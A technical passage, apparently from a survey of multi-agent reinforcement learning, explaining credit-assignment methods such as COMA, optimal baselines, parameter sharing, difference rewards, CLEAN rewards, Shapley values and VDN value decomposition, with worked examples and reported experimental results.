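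Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on fights between small armies in the video game StarCraft, with one agent controlling each unit. Researchers can't easily put this game into an arbitrary state and replay it from there, which rules out difference rewards from extra simulations. Every agent received the same reward, mainly the damage the team inflicted minus half the damage it took, with bonuses for kills and wins. Agents could see only as far as they could shoot. The table gives average win rates in percent at the end of training.

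| Team | Hand-coded rule | Separate critics, better of two versions | Central critic, ordinary baseline | COMA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 marines | 35 | 56 | 83 | 87 |
| 5 marines | 66 | 63 | 71 | 81 |
| 5 wraiths | 70 | 57 | 76 | 82 |
| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 63 | 27 | 39 | 47 |

The agents in the last two columns both learned from a critic that takes every agent's actions as input. One set used the value of the state as its baseline, and the other used the counterfactual average. The counterfactual baseline added 4 to 10 percentage points, although the gain for three marines is within the margin of error. For the mixed team, the hand-coded rule still beat COMA's average. No team had more than five agents, so these results are little evidence of how well COMA works with large groups.

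In theory it should cope well. Kuba and colleagues prove that COMA's excess variance is at most

(εᵢBᵢ)²/(1 − γ²)

where εᵢ and Bᵢ are the values of ε and B for agent i alone. The number of agents has disappeared. In the sum example, COMA with an exact critic multiplies a local advantage of 1/2 or −1/2 by a gradient term with the same value. The update is 1/4 in every round, with no noise at all, whether there are ten agents or a thousand.

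### When the critic is wrong

Kuba and colleagues report that COMA nevertheless performs badly on the harder maps of a standard StarCraft benchmark, so they tested it only on easy ones. One likely reason is that the critic has to learn Q from the same global reward. The bound doesn't account for errors in the critic because the proof assumes there are none.

With 1,000 agents in the sum example, G has a variance of 250, and each agent's choice contributes 0.25 of that, or 0.1%. Critics are trained to reduce the squared error of their predictions, so a critic can ignore one agent's action completely and still be almost perfect by that measure, predicting 99.9% of the variation in G. COMA would then give that agent an advantage of zero whatever it did, so the agent would learn nothing from the critic.

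Errors in the critic also do more lasting harm than noise. If the critic overrates one of an agent's actions, the agent keeps moving towards that action until the critic changes, even with a larger batch. Suppose each of the 1,000 agents has a true effect of 1, and the critic's estimates of these effects have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. About 23 agents would then have an estimate with the wrong sign and would move the wrong way in every update.

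COMA moves much of the dilution problem from the policies to the critic. The critic receives every agent's actions, so it may learn faster than separate agents, but Bagnell and Ng's lower bound also applies to it. If the designer knows that G is a sum, a critic with one weight for each agent needs only about 1,001 rounds. A general neural network must also learn this structure.

COMA's poor results may have other causes. Foerster and colleagues say that central critics are harder to train with many agents, but when they tried other critic designs, they found that the limit on group size came from exploration. Kuba and colleagues attribute the poor results to noise from the agent's own exploration, which COMA's baseline doesn't fully remove. Win rates alone can't separate these causes.

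### A baseline that also reduces the agent's own noise

The aristocrat utility is the best difference reward for an agent that compares average rewards. A policy gradient agent instead multiplies each reward by ∇ log π, which has a larger norm for actions the agent rarely takes. Rare actions therefore cause large updates and much of the noise in the gradient estimate.

Suppose an agent in the sum example already chooses 1 with probability 0.9. With COMA's baseline and an exact critic, its update is 0.01 when it chooses 1 and 0.81 when it chooses 0. Both updates make 1 more likely, and their average is 0.09, but most of the learning happens in the 10% of rounds when the agent chooses 0. If the baseline instead gives a weight of 0.1 to choosing 1 and 0.9 to choosing 0, the update is 0.09 in every round.

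Kuba and colleagues derive the best weights for any number of actions. Their optimal baseline is

b* = Σ_b πᵢ(b) w(b) Q(s, b, a₋ᵢ) / Σ_b πᵢ(b) w(b)

where w(b) is the squared length of ∇ log πᵢ(b). For a neural network with about 10,000 parameters, these lengths take a lot of computation. Kuba and colleagues therefore use the gradient with respect to the network's final outputs, which often has only about ten entries.

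They illustrate the effect with one agent that has three actions, while the other agents' actions stay fixed.

| Action | Probability | Q | Weight in optimal baseline | Q minus COMA's baseline (11.7) | Q minus optimal baseline (43.7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.14 | −9.7 | −41.7 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.43 | −10.7 | −42.7 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.43 | 88.3 | 56.3 |

The reported variance is 1,321 without a baseline, 1,015 with COMA's baseline and 673 with the optimal one. The COMA figure contains a small arithmetic error and should be about 1,020. The optimal baseline makes the value for action 1 a large negative number, but this adds little noise because action 1 is frequent and its gradient is therefore small. In exchange, the rare updates from action 3 become much smaller. With the optimal baseline, an agent could match the precision of COMA's using about a third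 fewer samples.

Kuba and colleagues tested the optimal baseline in StarCraft. They report that adding it to COMA made training steadier and rewards higher on three easy maps. They also added it to a multi-agent version of PPO, a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy. On one hard map the win rate rose from zero to 90%. On a map with 27 agents, the variance of the gradient's length fell by 40%.

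The gains were smaller in multi-agent MuJoCo, a set of simulated robots in which each agent controls one part of the body, such as a leg. The standard deviation of the gradient's length fell by 3% to 9% on four robots, though some of these differences are within the margin of error. The optimal baseline improved performance on most of the robots, and the gain was largest on the robot with six agents.

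The PPO results don't show how much the optimal baseline improves on COMA's. The PPO agents without the optimal baseline used the value of the state instead, which leaves in all of the other agents' noise. Switching to the optimal baseline removed both that noise and part of the agent's own. Kuba and colleagues also left out a standard PPO technique for estimating advantages because it doesn't work with their type of critic, so the rise from zero to 90% is a gain over a weakened version of PPO.

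### Sharing one policy

Parameter sharing can reduce noise without a counterfactual. If all agents use one policy, the learner adds up their updates. In the sum example, when every agent chooses 1 with probability 1/2, the total update is

Σᵢ (G − N/2)(aᵢ − 1/2) = (G − N/2)²

This is never negative, so the policy never moves the wrong way. The total has an average of N/4 and a standard deviation of √(N(N − 1)/8), which gives a signal-to-noise ratio of

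√(N/(2(N − 1)))

The ratio is 0.75 for ten agents and 0.71 for 1,000. In a large group, the average update exceeds zero by two standard errors after about eight rounds, while 1,000 agents with separate policies need 3,996 rounds.

This works because there is now only one thing to learn. *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (Le and Ta, 2026) describes the same benefit in MAPPO (multi-agent PPO), which combines all agents' samples into one large batch. However, the sum example needs eight rounds instead of four because samples from the same round share a reward and so are not independent.

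The benefit shrinks if agents have different roles. Suppose that each role has its own parameter, and M of the N agents play a given role. The signal-to-noise ratio for that role's parameter is

√(M/(M + N − 2))

| Roles among 1,000 agents | Agents per role | Signal-to-noise ratio | Rounds for a gap of two standard errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.71 | 8 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.30 | 44 |
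| 100 | 10 | 0.10 | 403 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.03 | 3,996 |

The number of rounds now depends mainly on the number of roles, so it hardly changes when new agents take existing roles, but it grows with N as before if every new agent brings a new role.

The same applies when agents that share one policy are in different situations. What one robot learns at a crossing may be irrelevant to what another should do in a warehouse. Their updates then change the policy in unrelated directions, so the signal doesn't accumulate across agents. A neural network may carry over part of what it learns from one situation to another, so it falls somewhere between the rows of the table.

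A shared policy also needs an input that identifies each agent's role. Suppose half of the agents should choose 1 and the other half 0, but the policy receives the same input for all of them. The updates from the two halves cancel on average, and no more than half of the agents can be expected to choose correctly. Foerster and colleagues included an identifying number in each unit's input so that units could behave differently. All the methods they tested used parameter sharing, so COMA's win rates reflect both parameter sharing and the counterfactual baseline.

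### Agents that update in turn

Variance can also grow because the agents' policies change. To keep agents from overshooting together, sequential methods such as HAPPO, a variant of PPO, update them one at a time, so that each can account for the earlier changes. But the agents collected their data before any of these changes, so a later agent has to reweight every sample by its importance ratio, which is the probability of the earlier agents' actions under their new policies divided by the probability under their old ones. If the agents act independently, this ratio is a product with one factor for each agent that has already updated.

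Suppose each update raises the probability of choosing 1 from 0.5 to 0.6. The factor for one agent is then 1.2 or 0.8, with an average of 1 and an average square of 1.04. After m agents, the product still has an average of 1, but its variance is

1.04ᵐ − 1

The variance is 0.5 with 10 agents, 50 with 100 and about 10¹⁷ with 1,000. A few samples with enormous weights then determine the whole update. If each agent moves only from 0.5 to 0.51, the variance with 1,000 agents is 0.5. To keep the variance constant, each agent's change must shrink in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of agents.

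Le and Ta show that the problem can arise from the shared reward itself. In their example, an even number of agents receive a reward of 1 if at least half of them choose action 1, and −1 otherwise. A positive advantage makes all of them favour the actions they have just taken, so the factors are mostly above 1. The product's average under the new policies equals its average square under the old ones. This average is at least 1.5^(m−1)/2 for the m-th agent, which is about 328 for the 17th.

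Le and Ta also measured the variance of the advantage in HAPPO during training on multi-agent MuJoCo, scaled so that the first agent's advantages had a standard deviation of 1. The variance peaked at about 10 for a robot with six agents, about 100 for one with eight, and over a million for a humanoid robot with 17. They note that not every update with high variance did harm. HAPPO also shuffles the order of the agents in every cycle, so the noise doesn't always affect the same agents.

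Le and Ta replace the product with 1 whenever it is larger than 1, which stops the variance from growing with the number of agents. This introduces a bias, because later agents ignore part of what the earlier ones have changed. Le and Ta prove that a version of their method still approaches a Nash equilibrium, though it may be a poor one.

In tests with nine MuJoCo robots, HAPPO with this limit did best overall. On a StarCraft map with 27 agents, it avoided the instability of ordinary HAPPO, though MAPPO, which has no such product, did slightly better. With at most three agents, the methods hardly differed. The limit was more useful after halving the number of parallel simulations, which also halved the data per update. HAPPO with the limit then beat ordinary HAPPO in five of six environments.

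### Batch size and step size

A designer can compensate for a noisy gradient by averaging more rounds before each update or taking smaller steps. Averaging T rounds divides the variance by T, so if the variance grows with N while the signal stays the same, the batch has to grow with N too.

The right step size follows from a standard argument. Let g be the true gradient, V the variance of its estimate from one round, and L the fastest rate at which the gradient can change as the parameter changes. A step of size η along the estimated gradient raises the expected reward on average by at least

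ηg² − (L/2)η²(g² + V/T)

The first term is the gain from moving in the right direction. The second limits the loss from overshooting, which grows with the noise. The step that makes this guaranteed gain largest is

η = (1/L) · g²/(g² + V/T)

At twice this size, the guaranteed gain is zero. For an agent with its own policy in the sum example, the best step is T/(T + N − 1) times the best step without noise, where T is the number of rounds in the batch and N is the number of agents. With 1,000 agents, the best step is 0.1% of the noise-free step for a batch of one round, 50% for 999 rounds and 80% for 3,996. With one shared policy, it is about a third of the noise-free step after a single round.

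The guaranteed gain per update shrinks by the same factor as the step, so the gain per round is proportional to 1/(T + N − 1). For 1,000 agents, taking larger steps after every 100 rounds therefore gives only about 9% less guaranteed gain per round than taking small steps after every round. Batches much larger than N waste rounds, because the noise is already small and the step can hardly get longer.

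## Estimating counterfactual rewards when the objective cannot be recomputed

A difference reward compares the G that occurred with the G that would have occurred if one agent had acted differently. In the bar and air-traffic experiments, the designers could calculate the second number because they had a formula or a simulator. The operator of a real delivery fleet may have neither. At the end of the hour, the operator knows how many parcels the fleet delivered, but not how many it would have delivered without robot 7. Methods for estimating that number differ mainly in what else the designer must know.

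### Working from the record

The difference reward is easiest to estimate when the unknown parts of G cancel. If G is a sum of terms and an agent affects only a few of them, its difference reward depends only on those few. This is why a visitor to the bar can calculate its difference reward from the attendance on the night it attends.

Wolpert and Tumer (2002), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, applied this idea to data networks. Agents at the routers decided where to send packets, and the goal was to keep the total cost of all traffic low. Each router can calculate what its packets cost with and without those bound for a given destination by setting that traffic to zero in its own records. It can then send the result to other routers with the usual routing messages.

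The designer still has to decide which records to clamp. Wolpert and Tumer clamped all traffic heading for the same destination in the same period. They ignored the effects on later costs and on what other routers learned, and called the resulting estimate "rather poor".

They compared these agents with routers that sent each packet along the lowest-cost path for that packet. On one network at the highest load, adding a link raised the average cost per packet from 72.0 to 87.4 with lowest-cost routing, but only from 72.3 to 73.4 with the difference reward. However, about half of the routing decisions in these tests came from an exact calculation with full knowledge of the network, used as a stand-in for a better learning algorithm. Without it, the agents did about as well as lowest-cost routing on a network of this shape, and worse on a larger one.

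Clamping is harder if the agents only set the starting conditions and the system then changes by itself. An exact answer would require one rerun per agent. Wolpert and Lawson (2001), in *Designing Agent Collectives For Systems With Markovian Dynamics*, avoid the reruns for systems in which each state depends only on the one before. If the dynamics are linear,

final state without agent i = observed final state − zᵢcᵢ

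where zᵢ is the agent's starting value and cᵢ lists how much one unit of it changes each final variable. Suppose an agent starts at 2, and each unit adds 3 to one final variable and takes 1 from another. The designer subtracts 6 from the first, adds 2 to the second and evaluates G. Quadratic dynamics need N such corrections per agent, and for other smooth dynamics Wolpert and Lawson use an approximation based on derivatives.

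In tests with 50 agents and linear dynamics, these rewards did better than the global reward, even when the agents could observe only a quarter of the final variables. With three quarters visible, Wolpert and Lawson compared two versions. The first subtracted from the full G a term based on the visible variables. This version is factored but keeps the noise from the hidden variables. The second used only the visible variables in both terms. Its factoredness was about 90%, but it was less noisy and consistently did better.

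### Fitting a model to observed rewards

These methods all need a formula for G. Without one, the designer can train a model to predict G from the agents' actions, then use it to estimate what G would have been if one agent had acted differently.

Proper and Tumer (2012), in *Modeling Difference Rewards for Multiagent Learning*, did this for simulated air traffic. The agents again set the spacing of aircraft, and G again combined penalties for delay and congestion. Their difference reward takes both terms from the model v:

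Dᵢ ≈ v(z) − v(z₋ᵢ, cᵢ)

The model had two small neural networks for each airport, one for delay and one for congestion. Each network took only the actions of the agents around its airport as input. Proper and Tumer trained each network on 10,000 random examples before the agents started learning. When they changed one agent's action in the model, the predictions for airports outside that agent's reach stayed the same, so those predictions and any errors in them cancelled out.

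In the largest test, with 400 airports, 395 agents and 14,295 flights, agents with the estimated difference reward did far better than agents with the global reward or a local one. The advantage was greater than in a smaller test based on US airspace. In *Multiagent Learning with a Noisy Global Reward Signal*, Proper and Tumer report costs 25% lower than with the global reward in air traffic, and nearly 200% more reward in a bar problem. However, the 2012 model needed more than the observed value of G. Proper and Tumer trained it on separate delay and congestion figures for every airport, using examples from a fast simulator.

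In *Approximating Difference Evaluations with Local Information*, Colby, Curran and Tumer (2015) gave each agent only its own state and action and the broadcast value of G. For each of its actions, the agent kept a running average of G, moving the average a tenth of the way towards each new value. Its reward was G minus the running average for a fixed comparison action. In a bar problem with 1,000 agents and ten nights, this reward did almost ten times better than the global reward. Agents learned more slowly with it than with the exact difference reward but ended at nearly the same level.

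This result is surprising because the subtracted average contains no information about what the other agents are doing in the current round. In the sum example, subtracting it would not reduce their noise at all. One possible explanation is that the average tracks slow changes in G while the group learns. An agent that compares an old estimate for one night with a recent estimate for another can mistake such a change for a difference between the nights. *All learning is local*, by Chang, Ho and Kaelbling, constructs a training signal from one agent's limited view with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. Filtering can also remove a slow drift, but if the others' choices are independent from round to round, an agent that doesn't observe them can't subtract their effect.

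### A reward network for policy gradients

Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, combine a learned model of the reward with REINFORCE. If the designer knows the reward function, their method is called Dr.Reinforce. The version for unknown rewards, Dr.ReinforceR, works as follows:

1. The agents act with their current policies, and the algorithm records the state, all actions and the shared reward r at each step.
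2. A neural network R learns to predict r from the state and the joint action by minimising the squared error.
3. For each agent and step, the network predicts the reward for each of the agent's possible actions, with the others' actions fixed. The algorithm averages these predictions, weighted by the agent's current policy π.
4. The algorithm subtracts this average from the observed reward: Δᵢ = r − Σ_b πᵢ(b | s) R(s, b, a₋ᵢ).
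5. The agent's difference return is the discounted sum of Δᵢ from the present step onward, which replaces the ordinary return in the REINFORCE update.

COMA's critic has to predict the whole future return, which changes as the policies change, and its training targets depend on its own earlier estimates. The reward network's target is fixed and directly observable.

Castellini and colleagues offer a proof that subtracting the network's predictions leaves the average update unchanged, however wrong the predictions are. This is true for tasks with one step, because the subtracted term doesn't depend on the agent's own action. The proof has a gap for longer tasks, because the difference return also subtracts predictions for later steps, which depend on the states that the agent's action has led to.

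Suppose a robot chooses between two rooms, and in the next step it receives 10 in the first room or 0 in the second, whatever it does there. An exact model predicts these rewards, so the difference reward is zero in both rooms and the robot never learns which to choose. In general, with an exact model, every later difference reward averages zero over the agent's own actions, so the average update reflects only the immediate reward. Subtracting only the prediction for the current step would avoid this bias, but it would not remove the noise from the other agents' later actions.

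The experiments used two tasks on a 10-by-10 grid. In the first, rovers had to spread out over an equal number of landmarks, and the reward at every step depended on the distance from each landmark to the nearest rover. In the second, predators earned a shared reward whenever a randomly moving prey was within one cell of any of them. Good immediate rewards may be enough to guide learning in both tasks. A predator that has learned to approach the prey from two cells away may also approach it from farther away.

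With exact rewards, the method learned good policies for every team size. With the reward network, it did equally well for three rovers and worse in larger teams, but still better than COMA. In the predator task, the network version performed close to the exact version, while COMA did worse than plain REINFORCE with five or eight predators. Castellini and colleagues chose all learning rates with three agents and reused them for larger teams, which may have put some methods at a disadvantage.

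The reward network's errors on randomly chosen states and actions grew with the number of agents in the rover task but stayed low in the predator task. Errors on such unfamiliar combinations matter because counterfactuals often involve actions the agents rarely take. Oliehoek writes in *AAMAS’21*, a short note on this work, that the function has to be "quite accurate" for this kind of subtraction.

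In a separate test with three agents, Castellini and colleagues added artificial noise to the values in the subtracted term. Normally and uniformly distributed noise did little harm, but noise that blanked out some values distorted the difference rewards, especially in the rover task. The test provides little evidence about how much network error is acceptable, because they averaged over 1,000 draws and symmetric noise cancels in such an average. A network makes the same error whenever it receives the same input, until further training changes it.

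### How errors in the model affect learning

The effect of model errors depends on whether the first term of the difference reward is the observed G, as in Dr.ReinforceR, or the model's prediction, as in Proper and Tumer's method. In a single round, subtracting a prediction from the observed G can add noise but not bias. If both terms come from the model, errors about the other agents tend to cancel, but the agent learns only what the model has captured about that agent's actions.

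The sum example with 1,000 agents shows how large this difference can be. G has a variance of 250, and one agent's choice changes it by 1. Suppose the model is exact for some agents and ignores the rest.

| Share of the variance in G that the model predicts | Typical error (standard deviation) | Agents the model ignores | Rounds needed with observed G minus prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 15.8 | 1,000 | about 4,000 |
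| 90% | 5.0 | 100 | about 400 |
| 99% | 1.6 | 10 | about 40 |
| 99.9% | 0.5 | 1 | about 4 |

With 1,000 agents, even a model that predicts 99% of the variance in G has a typical error larger than one agent's effect. If the difference reward uses the observed G as its first term, every agent can still learn the right action in about 40 rounds. If it uses the model for both terms, 990 agents need to try each action only once, but the other ten always get a difference reward of zero and never learn. To keep the typical error down to half of one agent's effect, the model can leave at most 1/N of the variance unexplained, which is 10% for ten agents and 0.1% for 1,000.

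The model also learns from the global reward, so it needs more data as the group grows. Suppose the designer knows that G is a weighted sum of the agents' choices, and fits the smallest weights that match the observations. With 1,000 agents, after 500 rounds, the model predicts about half the variance, and about 160 of its weights have the wrong sign. If every agent instead averaged its own rewards, about 240 agents would prefer the wrong action. The model's advantage becomes large only when the number of rounds approaches the number of agents. After 900 rounds, the model has about one weight with the wrong sign, while about 170 agents that average their own rewards still prefer the wrong action.

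If the effect of an agent's choice depends on each other agent's choice, the model must learn a separate weight for every pair of agents, or about 500,000 weights for 1,000 agents. A learned model can therefore remove dilution without much new training data only if the designer has other data, such as past records, or knows enough about G to keep the model small. Proper and Tumer use that kind of knowledge when they train a separate network for each airport.

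### Counting interchangeable agents

The model can also stay small if G doesn't depend on which agent does what. On the congested road, G depends only on the number of drivers, and a model that takes that number as its input doesn't grow when more drivers arrive.

Singh, Kumar and Lau, in *Learning and Exploiting Shaped Reward Models for Large Scale Multiagent RL*, apply this to agents that belong to a few types. Their model's input is a table that counts the agents taking each action in each state. With 20 sectors of airspace and five possible speeds, the table has 100 entries, whether there are 50 aircraft or 5,000. If positions are continuous, the designer first divides them into cells.

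To get the difference reward, Singh and colleagues take the derivative of the predicted reward with respect to the counts:

D(s, a) ≈ (1/M) [∂r/∂n(s, a) − ∂r/∂n(d)]

Here M is the number of agents, n(s, a) is the share of them in state s taking action a, and n(d) is the share in a default state and action. Agents that take the same action in the same state get the same difference reward, so the algorithm needs only one value per table entry.

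A derivative describes the effect of a tiny change, so this approximation works best when one agent is a small part of the whole. With four of ten drivers on the congested road, the derivative of G is 2, but removing a driver would lower G by 3. On a larger road with 1,000 potential drivers, where G is x(1,000 − x) and 400 are driving, the derivative is 200 and removing a driver would lower G by 201.

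In a navigation task with three agents, MADDPG and another method with central critics did better than Singh and colleagues' count-based method. As the number of agents grew to 20, the two central-critic methods got worse and the count-based method improved. A method based on the average behaviour of neighbours matched the count-based method with 20 agents, but took about 3,000 episodes instead of 1,000.

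Singh and colleagues also controlled the speeds of simulated aircraft. With 20 aircraft, almost all the methods did equally well, but with 100, the count-based method did best. They left out the global reward because agents that used it did not improve during training. They then trained agents on 20 days of traffic records from around Heathrow and tested them on ten other days, and the count-based method again did better than the others.

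In the air-traffic tests, the model learned from the penalties of individual aircraft instead of their total. When Singh and colleagues trained it to match only the total, overestimates for some aircraft could offset underestimates for others. Penalising each error separately gave much better results. This success therefore also depended on more detailed information than a single global reward.

An earlier count-based method (Nguyen, Kumar and Lau, 2018) assigns credit using predictions of the whole future return. Singh and colleagues argue that the immediate reward is easier to learn, and their method outperformed the earlier one in the air-traffic tests.

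### CLEAN rewards

A designer who can evaluate G for alternative actions can also stop agents from disturbing each other by exploring. HolmesParker and colleagues proposed CLEAN rewards for this purpose. Every agent carries out the action it currently considers best. Each agent also privately picks an alternative cᵢ, which it doesn't carry out, and learns from

Cᵢ = G(a₋ᵢ, cᵢ) − G(a)

where a is what the agents actually did. The agent uses this reward to update its estimate for cᵢ. In the sum example, Cᵢ is simply the difference between the agent's two choices, with no noise from the others.

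CLEAN rewards still need the value of G for an action that no agent took. If a model has to supply that value, it will have little training data on what other actions would do, because the agents never explore openly. The designer would have to train the model on earlier records or on a period of open exploration.

*Feature Selection as a Multiagent Coordination Problem* (Malialis, Brooks and colleagues, 2016) tested CLEAN rewards on a problem where the designer could recompute G from stored data. The task was to choose which genes a program should use to classify tissue samples, for example as cancerous or healthy. Each gene had one agent that decided whether to include it, so each of the three datasets had about 2,000 agents. G measured classification quality, with a penalty if the agents chose more genes than a set limit.

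With the global reward, the group was still choosing about 770 to 890 genes after 5,000 episodes, although the reported tests limited it to 10, 30 or 50. With CLEAN rewards, it always stayed within the limit after 3,000 episodes. This comparison doesn't account for computation. The global reward takes one evaluation of G per episode. CLEAN rewards require another evaluation for each agent that picks an alternative different from its actual choice, which is initially about 150 of 2,000 agents at the exploration rate in these tests.

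A higher G did not always mean better classification of new samples. For prostate cancer, accuracy on unseen samples was 84.8% with CLEAN rewards and 78.6% with the global reward. For leukaemia, it was 84.0% with CLEAN rewards and 93.3% with the global reward. Malialis and colleagues attribute the weaker results to overfitting, since the datasets had only 62 to 102 samples. The agents had maximised G, but G was an imperfect measure of what the designers wanted.

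### Shapley values

All the methods so far compare the full group with a group in which one agent acts differently. The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, also considers smaller groups. If the agents join one at a time, an agent's Shapley value is the average increase in G when it joins, taken over all possible joining orders.

In the earlier example with two tokens, both agents had a difference reward of zero when the group collected only the token worth 10. Whichever agent joins first adds 10 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 5. The agents' Shapley values always add up to G for the full group minus G with no agents.

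An exact calculation needs G for every possible group, which means 1,024 evaluations for ten agents and more than a million for twenty. Sampling reduces this number, since one random order takes about N evaluations and gives one estimate for every agent. But averaging 100 orders for 1,000 agents still takes about 100,000 evaluations per round, compared with 1,001 for the wonderful life utility. *Shapley Q-value* samples groups and uses a neural network to predict the contributions. Such a network must predict contributions in groups where many agents are missing, although the training data usually come from the full group.

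Shapley values can also give agents the wrong incentive. All drivers on the congested road contribute equally, so they share G equally. With x drivers, each has a Shapley value of x(10 − x)/x, or 10 − x, which is the driver's own payoff. Drivers who learn from it overfill the road. In the bar problem, too, the visitors on a given night are interchangeable, so their Shapley values are equal shares of that night's contribution. Agents rewarded with these equal shares got worse over time.

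## Value decomposition

Dr.ReinforceR and similar methods first learn to predict G and then calculate a reward for each agent from the predictions. Value decomposition combines these two steps by learning a value function for the whole group that is made up of one value function per agent. Each agent uses its own value function to choose its actions.

Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, introduced the simplest version, known as VDN. They assume that the group's expected return is approximately a sum:

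Q(h, a) ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂) + … + Q_N(h_N, a_N)

As before, hᵢ stands for agent i's observations so far and aᵢ for its action. Training repeats four steps:

1. Each agent's network takes the agent's own observations and outputs a value for each of its actions. The agent usually picks the action with the highest value and sometimes explores.
2. The algorithm adds up the values of the actions that the agents took. This total is its prediction of the group's return.
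3. It compares the prediction with a target, which is the global reward plus the discounted sum of every agent's highest value at the next step.
4. It adjusts all N networks together to reduce the squared difference between prediction and target.

No agent receives its own reward. After training, the designer discards the sum of the agents' values, and each agent picks the action with the highest value in its own network. Together, these actions also maximize the sum, because each term depends on only one agent's action. For ten agents with six actions each, the search covers only 60 values.

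### The lazy agent problem

Sunehag and colleagues wanted to fix a failure they had seen in central learners, which treat the whole team as one agent. In two-player teams, one player sometimes learned a useful policy while the other did almost nothing. They call this the lazy agent problem and illustrate it with a football team rewarded for the number of goals it scores. Once one player becomes the better scorer, a shot by the weaker player usually leads to a worse result, so the weaker player learns not to shoot and never improves.

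Separate learners had a different problem. Each agent saw only a small part of the map, so many rewards came from events it could not observe.

The experiments used seven two-agent tasks in grid mazes. In Fetch, the agents earned the team 3 points for picking up an item and 5 for bringing it back. In Switch, they had to pass each other, in some versions through narrow corridors. In Checkers, one agent earned ten times as much as the other for eating an apple and lost ten times as much for eating a lemon, so the less sensitive agent had to clear the lemons out of the way. Sunehag and colleagues trained each design ten times on every task, for 50,000 episodes per run.

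Separate agents with value decomposition did much better than independent learners and the central learner. A central learner that also used a learned sum did better than those two but worse than the separate agents with value decomposition. In Fetch, the two value functions had largely divided the team's rewards between the agents. When one agent was about to deliver an item, its own value rose, although the environment gave no information about which agent had earned the points.

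Summing the agents' values did not always prevent laziness. In the one-corridor version of Fetch, agents with separate networks still had the problem, and sharing network weights helped. Sharing weights caused trouble in Checkers, where the two agents' rewards differed greatly in size. The experiments had only two agents, so there was little dilution to remove, and Sunehag and colleagues left larger teams to later work.

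### What each agent's value function learns

In a task with a single round, least squares shows exactly what VDN learns. Suppose the agents choose their actions independently, and the algorithm has enough data to know all the averages. It looks for functions qᵢ that minimise

E[(G − Σⱼ qⱼ(aⱼ))²]

Consider only the rounds in which agent i takes action a. At the minimum, the prediction error in these rounds must average zero, since otherwise the algorithm could improve the fit by raising or lowering qᵢ(a). This gives

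qᵢ(a) = E[G | aᵢ = a] − Σⱼ≠ᵢ E[qⱼ]

The last term does not depend on a, because the others choose independently of agent i. The N functions together must average E[G], but least squares does not determine how they share this amount. Adding 1 to all of one agent's values and subtracting 1 from all of another's leaves every total unchanged. If the agents share it equally, the other N − 1 functions average (N − 1)/N of E[G] in total, and

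qᵢ(a) = E[G | aᵢ = a] − ((N − 1)/N) E[G]

In the sum example with 1,000 agents, G averages 500.5 when an agent chooses 1, 499.5 when it chooses 0, and 500 overall. The formula subtracts 499.5, so the agent's values for the two choices are 1 and 0, which is what each choice adds to G.

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, derive the same formula for tasks with many steps, where the training target replaces G. They assume that agents choose independently, every action has some chance of occurring, and each agent's observation reveals the underlying state. They also assume ample data, so their result doesn't show how many rounds the fit needs.

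VDN's formula for an agent's value resembles a difference reward with a counterfactual baseline. The aristocrat utility (AU) of action a, averaged over the other agents' actions, is E[G | aᵢ = a] − E[G]. VDN's value is higher by E[G]/N, which doesn't change how the agent ranks its actions. Q-learning needs this constant because the agents' values have to add up to a correct prediction, which becomes part of the next target. If every joint action earns a reward of 1, VDN assigns each agent 1/N, while AU assigns zero.

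AU also depends on the other agents' actions in the current round. For the delivery robot with three routes, AU differed between slow, normal and busy hours. VDN would learn only the averages of −1, 2 and −1, plus a constant, unless the robot could observe what kind of hour it was. Unlike AU, however, VDN does not require evaluating G for actions that the agents did not take.

In *QMIX*, Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018) report learned values that can be used to check the formula. They trained two agents for 5,000 episodes, with both acting completely at random. In one state of the game, the agents received a reward of 8 if both chose B, 1 if only one did, and 0 if neither did. G averages 0.5 when an agent chooses A, 4.5 when it chooses B, and 2.5 overall, so the formula gives −0.75 for A and 3.25 for B.

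| Joint action | Reward | Total from the formula | Total that VDN learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, A | 0 | −1.5 | −1.87 |
| A, B | 1 | 2.5 | 2.31 |
| B, A | 1 | 2.5 | 2.33 |
| B, B | 8 | 6.5 | 6.51 |

Independent Q-learners in the same state learned values of about 0.5 for A and 4.5 for B, which are the average rewards. VDN and independent learning both estimate B's value at about 4 points above A's. In a single round, with enough data and the same random behaviour, the two methods therefore rank an agent's actions the same way, but they differ in how much noise they have to average out.

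### How far the sum escapes dilution

An independent learner compares its own estimate with G, so the other agents' choices remain noise no matter how long it trains. VDN compares G with the sum of all agents' estimates. In the sum example, if the other 999 estimates are correct, subtracting them from G leaves exactly the remaining agent's contribution. That agent then needs to try each action only once.

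At the start of training, however, all 1,000 estimates are unknown. Suppose each agent's choice of 1 adds an unknown amount wᵢ, and G also includes an unknown constant c:

G = c + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_N a_N

Each round gives one equation in N + 1 unknowns, so with fewer than N + 1 rounds, many sets of contributions fit all the observed rewards exactly. VDN therefore still needs about N rounds and cannot beat Bagnell and Ng's lower bound.

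Value decomposition has an advantage over independent learning once there are more rounds than unknowns. Suppose an error with a standard deviation of 1 also affects G. After 2,000 rounds, a least-squares fit for 1,000 agents estimates each contribution with a standard error of about 0.06, so nearly every agent ranks its actions correctly. If the agents average their rewards separately, the standard error is 0.71 and about 80 of them still prefer the wrong action. The fit is more accurate because it accounts for the other agents' choices, which leaves only the error in G as noise.

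VDN approaches this fit through many small updates, so it can take longer. If it used each round for only one update, the squared error in the agents' estimated effects would halve about every 1.4N rounds at best, or every 1,400 rounds for 1,000 agents. Sunehag and colleagues store past experience and train on it repeatedly, so the agents learn more from each round.

Parameter sharing reduces the number of unknowns. If all agents use the same value function, the sum example has only two unknowns, the value of choosing 0 and the value of choosing 1. Two rounds with different totals are enough to find both, for any number of agents. With ten roles and one value function per role, finding the values takes about 11 rounds.

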